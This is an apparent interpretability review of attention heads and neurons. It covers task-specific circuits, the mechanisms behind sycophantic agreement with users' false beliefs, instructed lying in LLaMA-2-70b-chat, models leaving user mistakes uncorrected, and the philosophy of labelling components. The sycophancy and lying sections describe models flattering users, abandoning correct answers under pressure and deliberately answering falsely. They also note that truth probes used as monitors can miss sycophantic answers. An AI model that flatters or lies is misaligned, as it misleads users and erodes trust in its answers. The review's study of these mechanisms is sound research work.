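Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are task-specific in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the naming task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

Researchers scored every component on each of 1,000 examples of a task and kept the top 10 percent for each example. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They measured consistency, or reuse, as the average share of an example's top components that belong to the task's circuit. They measured the specificity gap as the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed.

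They used two automated methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). Both estimate the effects of patching many components at once.

| Parts in the circuit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

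Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent across examples but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but vary greatly. Sparse-autoencoder features don't seem to solve this problem. In Gemma 2 2B, they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The shared components matter. On most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and MLP layers hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size and type. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits included the same 14 MLP layers and three heads. One of these heads attended mainly to the start of the text, which suggests a general-purpose role.

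Addition was an exception. Components in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit accounted for 95 percent of accuracy on addition, compared with 25 percent on the other tasks. The naming task was an exception at the neuron level, because removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on the task.

The two methods also differed on which components matter. Their scores for the same components correlated at only 0.36. When the two methods' circuits for the same task were compared, an average of only 23 percent of the components in at least one circuit were in both, compared with 56 percent for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. In the Gemma models, more than 90 percent of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP layers.

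Researchers need to compare any overlap between the circuits for correct and incorrect answers with the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. Merullo and colleagues partly addressed this by counting only attention heads and noting that, in GPT-2 Small, a published circuit for comparing numbers shared essentially no heads with the naming circuit.

### Heads and neurons that are more specific

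Some attention heads seem to be task-specific. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zeroed many random sets of heads and used regression to estimate which ones a task depends on. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the top five heads for maths lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 60.5 points but the average on general benchmarks by only 1 point. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads accounted for most of the loss on maths. Earlier work had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

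This fits the exception that Li and Subramani found for addition. But Bair and colleagues left out MLP layers and set aside the heads that many tasks need, which they call universal heads. Removing one universal head from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on maths, 63 on coding and 38 on general benchmarks. Their result therefore shows only that some heads are task-specific.

Other studies find that the same process can involve both heads shared across tasks and heads specific to one task. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads used to recognise a task's possible labels from heads used to learn how to assign them. Removing the recognition heads found on one task also harmed performance on another task, while removing the learning heads had little effect on it. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports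 that searches on different kinds of facts find different sets of context-following heads, but that these sets share a core of heads that works across those kinds of facts.

Evidence for neurons with specific roles extends to larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the most important 0.1 percent of neurons and replaced their activations with those from a similar problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same domain but by only 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains.

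The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but the sets hardly overlapped. This supports Li and Subramani's finding that tasks share layers more than neurons, and fits claims that most neurons have one main function. Recruitment within a domain is still possible, since a neuron that only matters for arithmetic could support the right answer to one sum and the wrong answer to another.

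### When helpful heads are too weak

A model can make an error even if no component promotes a wrong answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, argue that some errors occur because the heads that identify the task are not active enough. They studied why a model may complete a task with one prompt and fail with another, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 17 simple tasks.

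Researchers read each head's output as if it were a prediction and found that some heads' outputs describe the task. They call these lexical task heads. When the prompt asks for an antonym, for example, some of these heads produce words such as "opposite" and "reverse". Other heads, called retrieval heads, then produce the answer. On average, 73 percent of a task's lexical heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples.

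Head 25 in layer 16 produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Its output changes, but its role in both tasks can be described as identifying the kind of answer needed.

When the model failed, fewer lexical heads were active and their outputs were weaker. In one case, the model had to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, but it sometimes named the film instead of "Dodge". Yang and colleagues suggest that the signal for the task was too weak to overcome the ordinary association between the car and the film.

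Replacing the lexical heads' outputs in failing prompts with scaled-up averages of their outputs from successful prompts corrected some of the errors. It also made more of the retrieval heads produce the correct answer and increased the amount they added to that answer's logit.

Yang and colleagues found that ambiguous examples can also weaken the heads for the intended task and strengthen those for a competing one. They gave the model examples of products and their makers, but one example paired the missile Hwasong-6 with "North Korea", which could be either its maker or its country. The model then answered "America" for the Bluesmobile, naming its country instead of its maker.

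Removing heads can distinguish weak activation from recruitment. When activation is weak, the heads for the intended task still favour the right answer, so removing one should make the error worse. Removing a recruited head, which supports the wrong answer, should reduce the error, as removing the cancellers did. Both problems could occur in the "America" example, with the heads for naming a maker too weak and the heads for naming a country, which would help with a question about countries, supporting the wrong answer.

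The evidence for weak activation has three limitations. Yang and colleagues identified the shared heads using prompts that the model answered correctly, so we should expect the heads to be somewhat less active on prompts it fails. Activating the heads to repair a failure also gives the model a strong signal for the task, which could correct the error even if something else caused it. Finally, the heads' importance varied widely by task, and activating them recovered from about 10 to 90 percent of performance.

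## What do truth-tracking heads do when a model flatters or lies?

Removing a head that favours the right answer should make errors more common. In Gemma-2-2B, removing attention heads that respond to false claims made the model agree with users' false beliefs far more often. Such agreement is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to flatter users or go along with their beliefs. A model that agrees with a false belief may have failed to detect the mistake, or may have detected it and agreed anyway.

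Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation, using twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from five labs. There is fairly good evidence that these models register the mistake. But in most of the models tested, the heads that register it seem to work against the agreement, so their activity during an error doesn't mean they cause it.

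### The same heads respond to false claims in two tasks

Pandey used trivia questions to write two kinds of prompt. In one, the user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model has to judge whether a statement is true or false. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads in three steps:

1. Average each head's output at the end of the prompt, once over false claims and once over true ones.
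2. Subtract one average from the other.
3. Rank the heads by the length of the resulting vector.

A head therefore ranks high if its output changes a lot when the claim is false, whatever that change does to the answer. The two tasks used different questions, so heads couldn't rank high in both just by responding to particular names.

Pandey then compared the top heads in the two rankings, 15 of 208 in Gemma-2-2B and 72 of 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B. The two lists shared 13 heads in Gemma and 57 in Llama, compared with about one expected by chance in each model. Across the twelve models, the lists shared between 40 and 87 percent of their heads, with a median of 67 percent. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap fell from 13 heads to 5.

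Both rankings compare false claims with true ones, not prompts where the model agreed with prompts where it disagreed. The overlap therefore shows that the same heads respond to falsehood in both formats, but not that they produce the agreement. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that heads found this way probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion.

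Pandey also tested the connections between heads with path patching, a form of activation patching in which only one later head, or only the final output, receives the copied value. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.993. The correlation was the same for 229 connections in Phi-4. This suggests that the strong connections are the same in both tasks, though a few strong connections can produce a very high correlation even if most of the others do almost nothing.

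Patching whole heads gave less uniform results. Of the 15 heads whose patching changed the answer most in each task, the two tasks shared 10 in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the first method had found 21 of 32 shared. Heads whose outputs change in both tasks don't always affect the answer in both.

### What happens without these heads

The most informative experiment replaced the outputs of the shared heads with zeros. In Gemma-2-2B, the model's rate of agreement with false beliefs rose from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent. The heads had been reducing the agreement, which doesn't fit Pandey's conclusion that they "drive sycophantic agreement."

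The heads' output supports this reading. In Gemma-2-2B, one end of their shared direction matches words such as "neither" and "none", and the other end matches "yup" and "agreed". When a claim is false, the heads push the model towards rejecting it. Without that push, the model might also agree more with users who are right, so a full test would measure that too. Accuracy on true-or-false statements stayed stable, so the model doesn't need these heads for that task, even though they also respond to falsehood there.

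For six models, the table shows how zeroing the shared heads changed the logit of agreeing minus the logit of disagreeing. For comparison, Pandey zeroed random heads with equally large output weights.

| Model | Shared heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
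| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

Zeroing the shared heads shifted five models towards agreeing with false beliefs, although in Mistral it had little more effect than zeroing random heads. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every false belief, but zeroing the heads lowered that rate by 61 percentage points, so the heads seem to support the error in this model. Its true-or-false accuracy was at chance, 50 percent, both before and after, so that test couldn't show whether zeroing the heads affected its factual judgement. The same ranking method can evidently pick out heads with opposite effects in different models.

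Another of Pandey's tests seems to contradict the Gemma result. Ablating all of Gemma-2-2B's attention heads except two of the shared ones raised the model's rate of agreement with false beliefs from 32 to 58 percent. But a model with only two working heads can barely process the question. As with the isolated naming circuit in GPT-2 Small, the heads may behave differently in isolation than in the full model.

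### Larger models and further training

The two 70-billion-parameter models didn't clearly depend on the shared heads. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages raised agreement by 3.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17, and by 3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Pandey attributes the Llama-3.1 result to redundancy, since the 57 shared heads are only about 1 percent of the total and others may carry the same signal. For Llama-3.3, Pandey suggests that agreement had little room to change because it started at 3.5 percent, though it could still have risen much further.

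Removing the signal itself had a larger effect. Pandey removed the direction that separates false user claims from true ones from the residual stream, regardless of which heads had written it. Agreement rose by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. This supports the redundancy explanation, but Pandey didn't check whether the intervention also made the models worse at handling ordinary text.

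The choice of replacement value may matter here too. In Llama-3.3-70B, zeroing the shared heads' outputs shifted the logits strongly towards agreement, while replacing them with their average hardly changed the agreement rate. Part of the zeroing effect could therefore come from removing a constant push against agreement, which averaging preserves. In Gemma-2-2B, both methods had clear effects.

Llama-3.3-70B has the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B but newer training in how to respond to users. This training cut its agreement with false beliefs from 39 to 3.5 percent, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey also trained two smaller models to prefer replies that correct a mistaken user. Agreement fell from 28 to 2 percent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained on false user beliefs recognised false statements about as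 well as before.

Pandey takes this to mean that training changes how the model uses the signal but doesn't remove it. We should expect this if the heads restrain agreement, because removing them wouldn't reduce sycophancy. The rankings for the two tasks also remained about as similar in Zephyr-7B, a retrained version of Mistral-7B that was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original. Finding these heads in a model therefore doesn't indicate how often it will flatter.

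Some of this machinery probably exists before models learn to be assistants. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already shared 7 of its top 15 heads between the two tasks. Similarly, *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo) reports that base models from four families abandon correct answers under pressure from other AI agents in the same way as their instruction-tuned versions.

### Shared heads can write in different directions

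Pandey also tested agreement with contested opinions that are neither right nor wrong, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, and again found many of the same heads. In Gemma-2-2B, 4 of the top 15 heads were on all three lists, for false user beliefs, false statements and opinions. In Llama-3.3-70B, 29 of the top 72 were. But the heads' outputs for opinions were almost unrelated to their outputs for factual mistakes.

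A simplified head with a two-number output shows how this can happen. Suppose its output changes by (3, 0) when a factual claim is false, and by (0, 3) when a user switches sides on the pizza question. Both changes have length 3, so the head ranks equally high on both tasks. But the changes are perpendicular, so the cosine between them is 0 (it would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction and −1 if they pointed in opposite directions). Removing the head would remove both signals, while steering along the first direction would leave the second unchanged. Real heads often have 128 dimensions to write in, which leaves room for many unrelated signals.

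The opinion contrast also differs from the factual one because it compares agreeing with disagreeing instead of false with true, so the directions may not match. Zeroing the heads on all three lists had small effects on opinions, shifting Gemma-2-2B slightly towards agreement and lowering agreement by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B.

The same distinction helps reconcile Pandey's study with *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), which seems to conflict with it. Genadi and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B in short conversations. The model answered a question, the user replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model sometimes abandoned a correct answer. They trained a probe on each head to separate conversations where the model abandoned its answer from those where it kept it, and compared these probes with ones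 trained to detect truthfulness.

| Behaviours compared | Top heads in common | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| False user beliefs and false statements (Pandey) | 40–87% | 0.43 to 0.81 |
| Those two and contested opinions (Pandey) | 27–68% in four models | between −0.14 and 0.14 |
| Giving in to doubt and truthfulness (Genadi and colleagues) | 32% | −0.22 |

Steering confirmed that the two directions in the last row do different things. In Gemma-3-4B, steering along the truthfulness direction made the first and second answers more accurate but didn't reduce how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Steering along the sycophancy direction reduced that rate from 40.7 to 34.4 percent in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7 to 25 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. Genadi and colleagues conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure have related but distinct mechanisms.

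Pandey attributes the low similarity to differences in prompt format and to probes that pick up task-specific details. A more basic difference is that Pandey compared false claims with true ones, while Genadi and colleagues compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm, after a correct first answer in both. Their paired examples are identical until the model's second reply, so the probes probably detected features of that reply, including apologies such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!" Low similarity between that signal and a truth direction is not evidence against the overlap Pandey reported.

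A third study found a common direction that probes trained on one kind of falsehood tend to miss. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B questions from users who described themselves as experts and stated an answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely detected when the model switched to the user's answer (AUROC of about 0.55). A probe trained on every kind of falsehood in the study worked well on all of them.

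The gap was smaller in the base models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on factual, fictional and logical truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers before assistant training and 0.62 after. So training can move the directions apart even if, as Pandey found, the important heads stay largely the same. This separation is a problem for truth probes used as monitors.

### Heads that carry the user's answer

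If the heads that register a mistake often oppose agreeing with the user, other components must produce the agreement. Chen, Ying and colleagues looked for these components in Llama-3.1-8B, using four-choice science questions that the model answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong option. As a control, they used a prompt without a user opinion and swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one. The swap also changed the model's answer letter, but correctly, so heads that mattered only with the opinion were likely to be handling it.

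The researchers copied each head's output from the plain question into the other two prompts. From layer 17 onwards, largely the same heads mattered in both cases. Probes on these late heads could read the correct answer when the model saw the plain question, and the user's wrong answer when the prompt included the user's opinion. These heads pass on whichever answer the model is about to give, so they support wrong answers in the same way as correct ones. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which heads copy whichever option they attend to and persuasion mainly changes where they attend.

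Several layers earlier, a different group of heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Removing a few of these "opinion heads" eliminated most sycophantic answers and barely lowered accuracy on plain questions. However, the researchers removed them in an order that favoured this outcome. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. All the stated opinions were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads are specific to errors. They would presumably carry a correct opinion as well, and removing them could then deprive the model of useful information.

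Eight of the top ten opinion heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Some heads changed sign, opposing the switch when the user proposed an answer and promoting it when the user only expressed doubt.

This could be role reversal. Probes could read the original correct answer from several of these heads after the user expressed doubt, and Chen, Ying and colleagues suggest that the heads suppress it. The patching shows that the heads promote the switch, but finding the correct answer in them doesn't show how. The result is also another reason to be cautious when comparing Pandey's work with that of Genadi and colleagues, because Pandey's users stated an answer and Genadi's only expressed doubt.

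### Lying on instruction

In an earlier study, *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) localised lying to a small set of heads. They told LLaMA-2-70b-chat to answer easy true-or-false questions either honestly or falsely. The model answered more than 95 percent of the questions correctly with the best honest prompts, and often less than 5 percent with the best lying prompts. A model can score that far below chance only if it has information about which answer is right.

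In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs. After about layer 23, many gave the wrong answer on lying runs almost every time, and the directions for truth in honest and lying runs became nearly opposite. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses that estimate in layers 19 to 23.

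Patching supported this location, since copying the outputs of all the heads in those five layers from an honest run into a lying one raised accuracy from 2 to 63 percent. The effect depended on including 46 particular heads, 0.9 percent of the total. Patching only these gave 83 percent accuracy on a set of scientific facts. Copying the same heads' outputs from a lying run into an honest one lowered accuracy from 96 to 19.5 percent.

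The two runs used the same statements but different instructions, so the heads must carry either the instruction or the answer that follows from it. Either way, they help when the model should be honest and hurt when it should lie. The researchers selected the heads using only 50 statements, and patching worked less well on some other topics. For statements about inventions, patching restored accuracy to 40 percent, compared with 81 percent for the honest model.

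These heads behave differently from the ones that reduced agreement in Gemma-2-2B. In seven newer models, Pandey found that 25 to 74 percent of the top heads for instructed lying were also top heads for false user beliefs. But the ranking measures only how much a head's output changes, so it can't show whether a shared head contributes to the lie or counteracts it.

### Mistakes left uncorrected in routine tasks

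Models may also let a false claim pass when nobody pressures them to agree or tells them to lie. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 requests that each contained a factual mistake, such as a request to summarise Einstein's Nobel speech on relativity, when his prize was for explaining the photoelectric effect. They presented each request alone and then as part of a routine task, with details about the user's work, a required format and an instruction that discouraged extra comments.

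All eight models tested corrected fewer mistakes in routine tasks than in isolation. GPT-5.1 corrected 96 percent in isolation but only 10 percent in the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99 and 68 percent. The task rates probably understate how often a model corrects a mistake in a single request, because each mistake could appear in up to ten contexts and one uncorrected reply seems to have been enough to count it as uncorrected. A model that leaves out a correction may also be following the instruction not to comment.

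Chen, Lin and colleagues examined 134 of these cases in Qwen3.5-9B. The model's internal vectors at the false claim were almost identical whether or not it went on to correct the mistake (cosines above 0.99), and its uncertainty about the words of the claim was also closely matched. The researchers conclude that the model registers the error in both cases. However, the same words should produce similar vectors and uncertainty even if the model hasn't detected an error. Comparing each false claim with a true version would be a better test.

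Steering gives stronger evidence that the information is available. Adding a direction that separates correction from compliance made Qwen correct 58 percent of the mistakes it had let pass. In a smaller test, a random direction produced corrections in 10 percent of cases.

Attention may explain part of the failure. When the model complied, its early layers attended about 40 percent less to the false claim than when it corrected the mistake, while its late layers attended more than twice as much. By the late layers, the vectors at the end of the prompt already differed clearly between the two outcomes. The study compared whole layers, so it doesn't show whether the heads that respond to false claims were active in these cases, or whether they made a correction more likely.

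## Should components be labelled good or bad?

Researchers often name a component after the good or bad effect they first saw it have. In their 2024 survey of attention heads, Zheng and colleagues list "truthfulness heads" and "accuracy heads", which they say help a model reach true and correct answers. They also list "vulnerable heads", which are overly sensitive to certain forms of input and can cause wrong answers, and advise minimising their influence.

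Many other names in the survey describe what a head does or writes. An induction head continues a pattern, and a "negative head" favours answering no to yes-or-no questions, which helps when the correct answer is no. Some names combine a description with a judgement. The survey defines "amplification heads" as heads that strengthen the signal for the correct option in multiple-choice questions. On questions the model gets right, such a head would look the same as one that strengthened whichever option the model was about to choose, as the amplifier layers did for arithmetic signs.

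The same name can also refer to different components. The survey's "consistency heads" keep a model's answers the same when someone rewords a question, while the consistency heads in the work on checking arithmetic compare two numbers.

### What it means to call a head helpful

Calling a head helpful usually means that an average is positive:

average effect = mean over a set of prompts of (margin with the head − margin without it)

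This average depends on the prompts, the wrong answer used to compute the margin, and what replaces the head's output. Changing any of these, or measuring accuracy instead of the margin, can change whether the head is labelled good or bad, even though the model stays the same.

The head in the 100-question example always adds 2 logits to the answer stated in the prompt. Without it, the model gets two-thirds of the questions with true statements right and all of those with false statements. If only the share of true statements changes, the results are:

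| True statements | Head's mean contribution | Accuracy with the head | Accuracy without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +1.6 | 90% | 70% |
| 75% | +1.0 | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | +0.4 | 60% | 80% |
| 30% | −0.8 | 30% | 90% |

When 60 percent of statements are true, the head still raises the average margin but lowers the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so whether it is helpful or harmful depends on the measure. Someone who tested it at 90 percent would correctly call it helpful, but would be wrong to expect it to improve accuracy at 60 percent.

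The advice about vulnerable heads has the same gap. A head that is sensitive to the form of a prompt causes errors when the form is misleading, but it may help when the form is informative, such as when a list of countries and capitals shows what kind of answer should come next. Whether weakening the head improves the model's accuracy overall depends on how often each situation occurs in use.

The name "truthfulness head" is also stronger than the evidence supports. Zheng and colleagues base it on a strong correlation between the heads' activity and truthful answers, and on experiments in which steering along those heads' directions improved answers. A head can meet both conditions without promoting the true answer on every prompt. Pandey ranked heads that respond to false claims, and found heads that opposed agreement with false beliefs in Gemma-2-2B but heads that seemed to support it in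 Qwen3-8B.

### Labels that leave out the verdict

Alternatively, a component can be labelled by what it writes. "Pushes towards minus" describes the stamp layers equally well whether minus is right or wrong, and it predicts that they will do harm when the correct sign is plus. Such a label may apply to only one version of a model, since one of Qwen's stamp layers still supported pluses before the model learned to follow instructions. Labels of this kind also suit few attention heads, because what a head writes usually depends on where it attends.

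It often makes more sense to label a head by its operation, such as "copies from the prompt", but these labels can fail too. In Gemma, two of the four most influential context heads reversed their effect when a coherent false passage replaced a single false sentence, so the label was wrong for them on the longer prompts. Adding "unless the prompt contains a detailed passage" could correct the label, but a label that gains an exception after every failure predicts very little.

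Head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small is usually called a "negative name mover", because it lowers the right answer in the task of naming who receives something. That name would be a poor guide to what the head does on prompts claiming that Google developed the iPhone, where it supports the right answer. "Lowers whatever earlier layers are about to copy" is a better label because it describes the head's operation, which is the same in both cases.

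The most cautious option is to report the sign of the effect and the conditions of the test. For the cancellers in Wang's smallest model, researchers might write "zeroing these six heads raises the correct label's margin by 0.29 logits on comparison rules". This stays true even if the same heads support correct antonyms, but it doesn't predict what they will do on a third task. Researchers therefore also need a label for a component's operation or content, which serves as a hypothesis about new prompts. The signed effects are the evidence for or against that hypothesis.

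### Two meanings of "function"

Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about what it means for a part to have a function. In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is its causal role, meaning what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system that we want to explain. For instance, if we want to explain how the body delivers oxygen, the heart's function is to pump blood.

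The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) points out that this approach can also describe how a part contributes to disease or death. It can't count anything as a malfunction, because a heart that can't pump lacks that function. Ruth Millikan adds that a causal role is definite only once someone has specified the capacity, the inputs and the background conditions. Her example in *Biofunctions* (2021) is a washing machine, which we could analyse as a system for cleaning clothes or for rattling the dishes in the cupboard, since nothing in the machine determines which analysis to use.

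The copying head has one function when we explain correct answers and another when we explain errors. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither makes the head good or bad. A signed effect essentially measures a component's causal role under stated conditions.

The main rival view defines a part's function by its history. For Neander (1991), the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a broader version that also covers tools, words and customs. On this view, a part can have a function it cannot perform, just as a defective can opener is still for opening cans.

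An undamaged part can also fail if the conditions that helped its ancestors succeed are missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards oxygen-free sediment, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death, even though their own magnets are working as they always have.

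A copying head given a false prompt seems to be in a similar position. If training favoured the head because earlier text usually helps predict later text, then the head is working properly when it copies a false statement, and the error comes from the abnormal prompt.

Dretske saw that whether the bacteria's magnets failed depends on what their function is, and the same problem arises here. The magnets succeeded if their function is to align with the local magnetic field, but failed if it is to lead the bacteria away from oxygen. Selection favoured both effects, because the magnets led the bacteria away from oxygen by aligning with the field. Similarly, a copying head that repeats a wrong answer succeeds if its function is to reproduce the stated answer and fails if its function is to supply the correct one. As long as most statements in the training text were true, the head's training history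 is consistent with either function.

Even if we could settle on one description, it wouldn't justify calling the head good. Millikan stresses that the "proper" in "proper function" means the part's own and implies no praise, and that a part's proper function is not what it does on average. A head's average effect on a benchmark therefore measures something different from what training favoured it for.

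### Does training select components?

The analogy with selection is partly right. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its prediction error, so a head has its current parameters partly because of the effects of earlier versions. Some philosophers already apply the concept of selection beyond evolution, to learning and to processes within one lifetime that keep some structures and lose others.

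But Millikan's basic definition applies to items copied from earlier ones, and attention heads don't reproduce. Training adjusts all the heads together, and how much a change to one helps depends on what the others do. It is also unclear what training would be selecting. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) examines the idea that circuits compete to survive training and finds that the idea's predictions vary greatly with how one defines a circuit and its environment. A related problem appears in Nguyen and colleagues' toy model, where training favours a head that worsens performance on one of two tasks.

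A more serious problem is that the first and longest stage of training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. A document that says Google developed the iPhone may well repeat the claim, and a model that copies "Google" will then predict the text correctly. Training can therefore favour copying a falsehood under normal conditions, and the answer is an error only by the standard of a user who wants the truth.

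Later training to be a helpful assistant changes what counts as success, and a head formed under the old objective may acquire a new use. It is then unclear which use is the head's function. Biologists face the same question about feathers, which may have spread first because of their role in mating displays and only later because they helped with flight. Some philosophers respond that only recent selection determines a function. On that view, assistant training would determine the function of a chat model's heads, but most of a head's parameters may have been set before that training.

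History also isn't needed to predict what a component will do. The component's causal role is enough to predict errors on a particular prompt. Millikan accepts that an exact double of a person, formed by chance, would have a heart with no proper function, because the heart would have no history. Likewise, a language model whose parameters came together by chance would have no selected functions, but it would give the same right and wrong answers as a trained model with the same parameters. Training history is more useful for explaining why a component exists and for guessing where it might fail on untested prompts.

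### The case for simple labels

Short labels for model components can be as convenient as saying that the heart pumps blood, which misleads nobody even though it leaves out the conditions under which the heart doesn't. They are especially convenient when a component's role holds over a wide range of inputs. For example, the false induction heads that Halawi and colleagues chose on a toy dataset also mattered on real datasets, and the heads that Li, Chen and Tong selected with one kind of fact also worked for other kinds.

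Labelling a component good or bad is sometimes reasonable. Someone who runs a model on one kind of prompt needs to know whether removing a head would help on average. If tests on a representative sample show that it would, "harmful" is a reasonable summary. The label can mislead when other people reuse it for different prompts, but naming the model and the kind of prompt would prevent most of these mistakes. "Harmful to GPT-J on prompts with false labels" is still short, and it shows what someone would have to check before removing the heads elsewhere.

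### Do neurons have one main job?

Simple labels like "good" and "bad" would be easier to defend if components had stable meanings. For years, most researchers thought that neurons lacked stable meanings, and Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to study. This view was a major reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

Several studies from 2026 challenge that view. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 percent of these halves have one main job, another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2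 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata says the exact figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

A technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest. Short descriptions of the neurons could distinguish text that activates them from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

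Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), from Anthropic, examined what neurons write as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel, though these contexts are otherwise unrelated. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention "John", so a label based on its inputs would have missed its effect on the answer.

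These claims are still in dispute. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The study didn't test whether each neuron has one main function. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems that nobody has yet seen in use. A description that works on a large sample of text may not cover the unusual prompts where such problems appear. Tigges and colleagues were themselves able to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

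### Why a fixed meaning doesn't fix the effect

Suppose the claims about neurons are entirely correct. A neuron would still have no fixed effect on whether answers are right. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that a neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector to the residual stream. Leaving aside the final normalisation, its direct contribution to the answer margin is therefore:

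activation × (the fixed vector's push towards the right answer − its push towards the wrong answer)

The vector stays the same from prompt to prompt, but the correct answer changes. Suppose the "John" neuron has an activation of 2 and, for each unit of activation, raises the logit of "John" by 0.5 relative to "Matthew". On a question about the traditional author of the fourth Gospel, it adds 1 logit to the correct answer's margin. If it were equally active on a question about the first Gospel, whose traditional author is Matthew, it would still raise the logit of "John" relative to "Matthew", and so would subtract 1 logit from the margin.

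Cammarata's 90 percent figure is therefore compatible with the evidence that components support both right and wrong answers. A neuron with a single clear meaning is a good candidate for supporting both, because it writes the same thing whenever it is active, even when that is wrong. The argument doesn't extend directly to attention heads, which have no single output vector and can write "John" on one prompt and "Google" on another.

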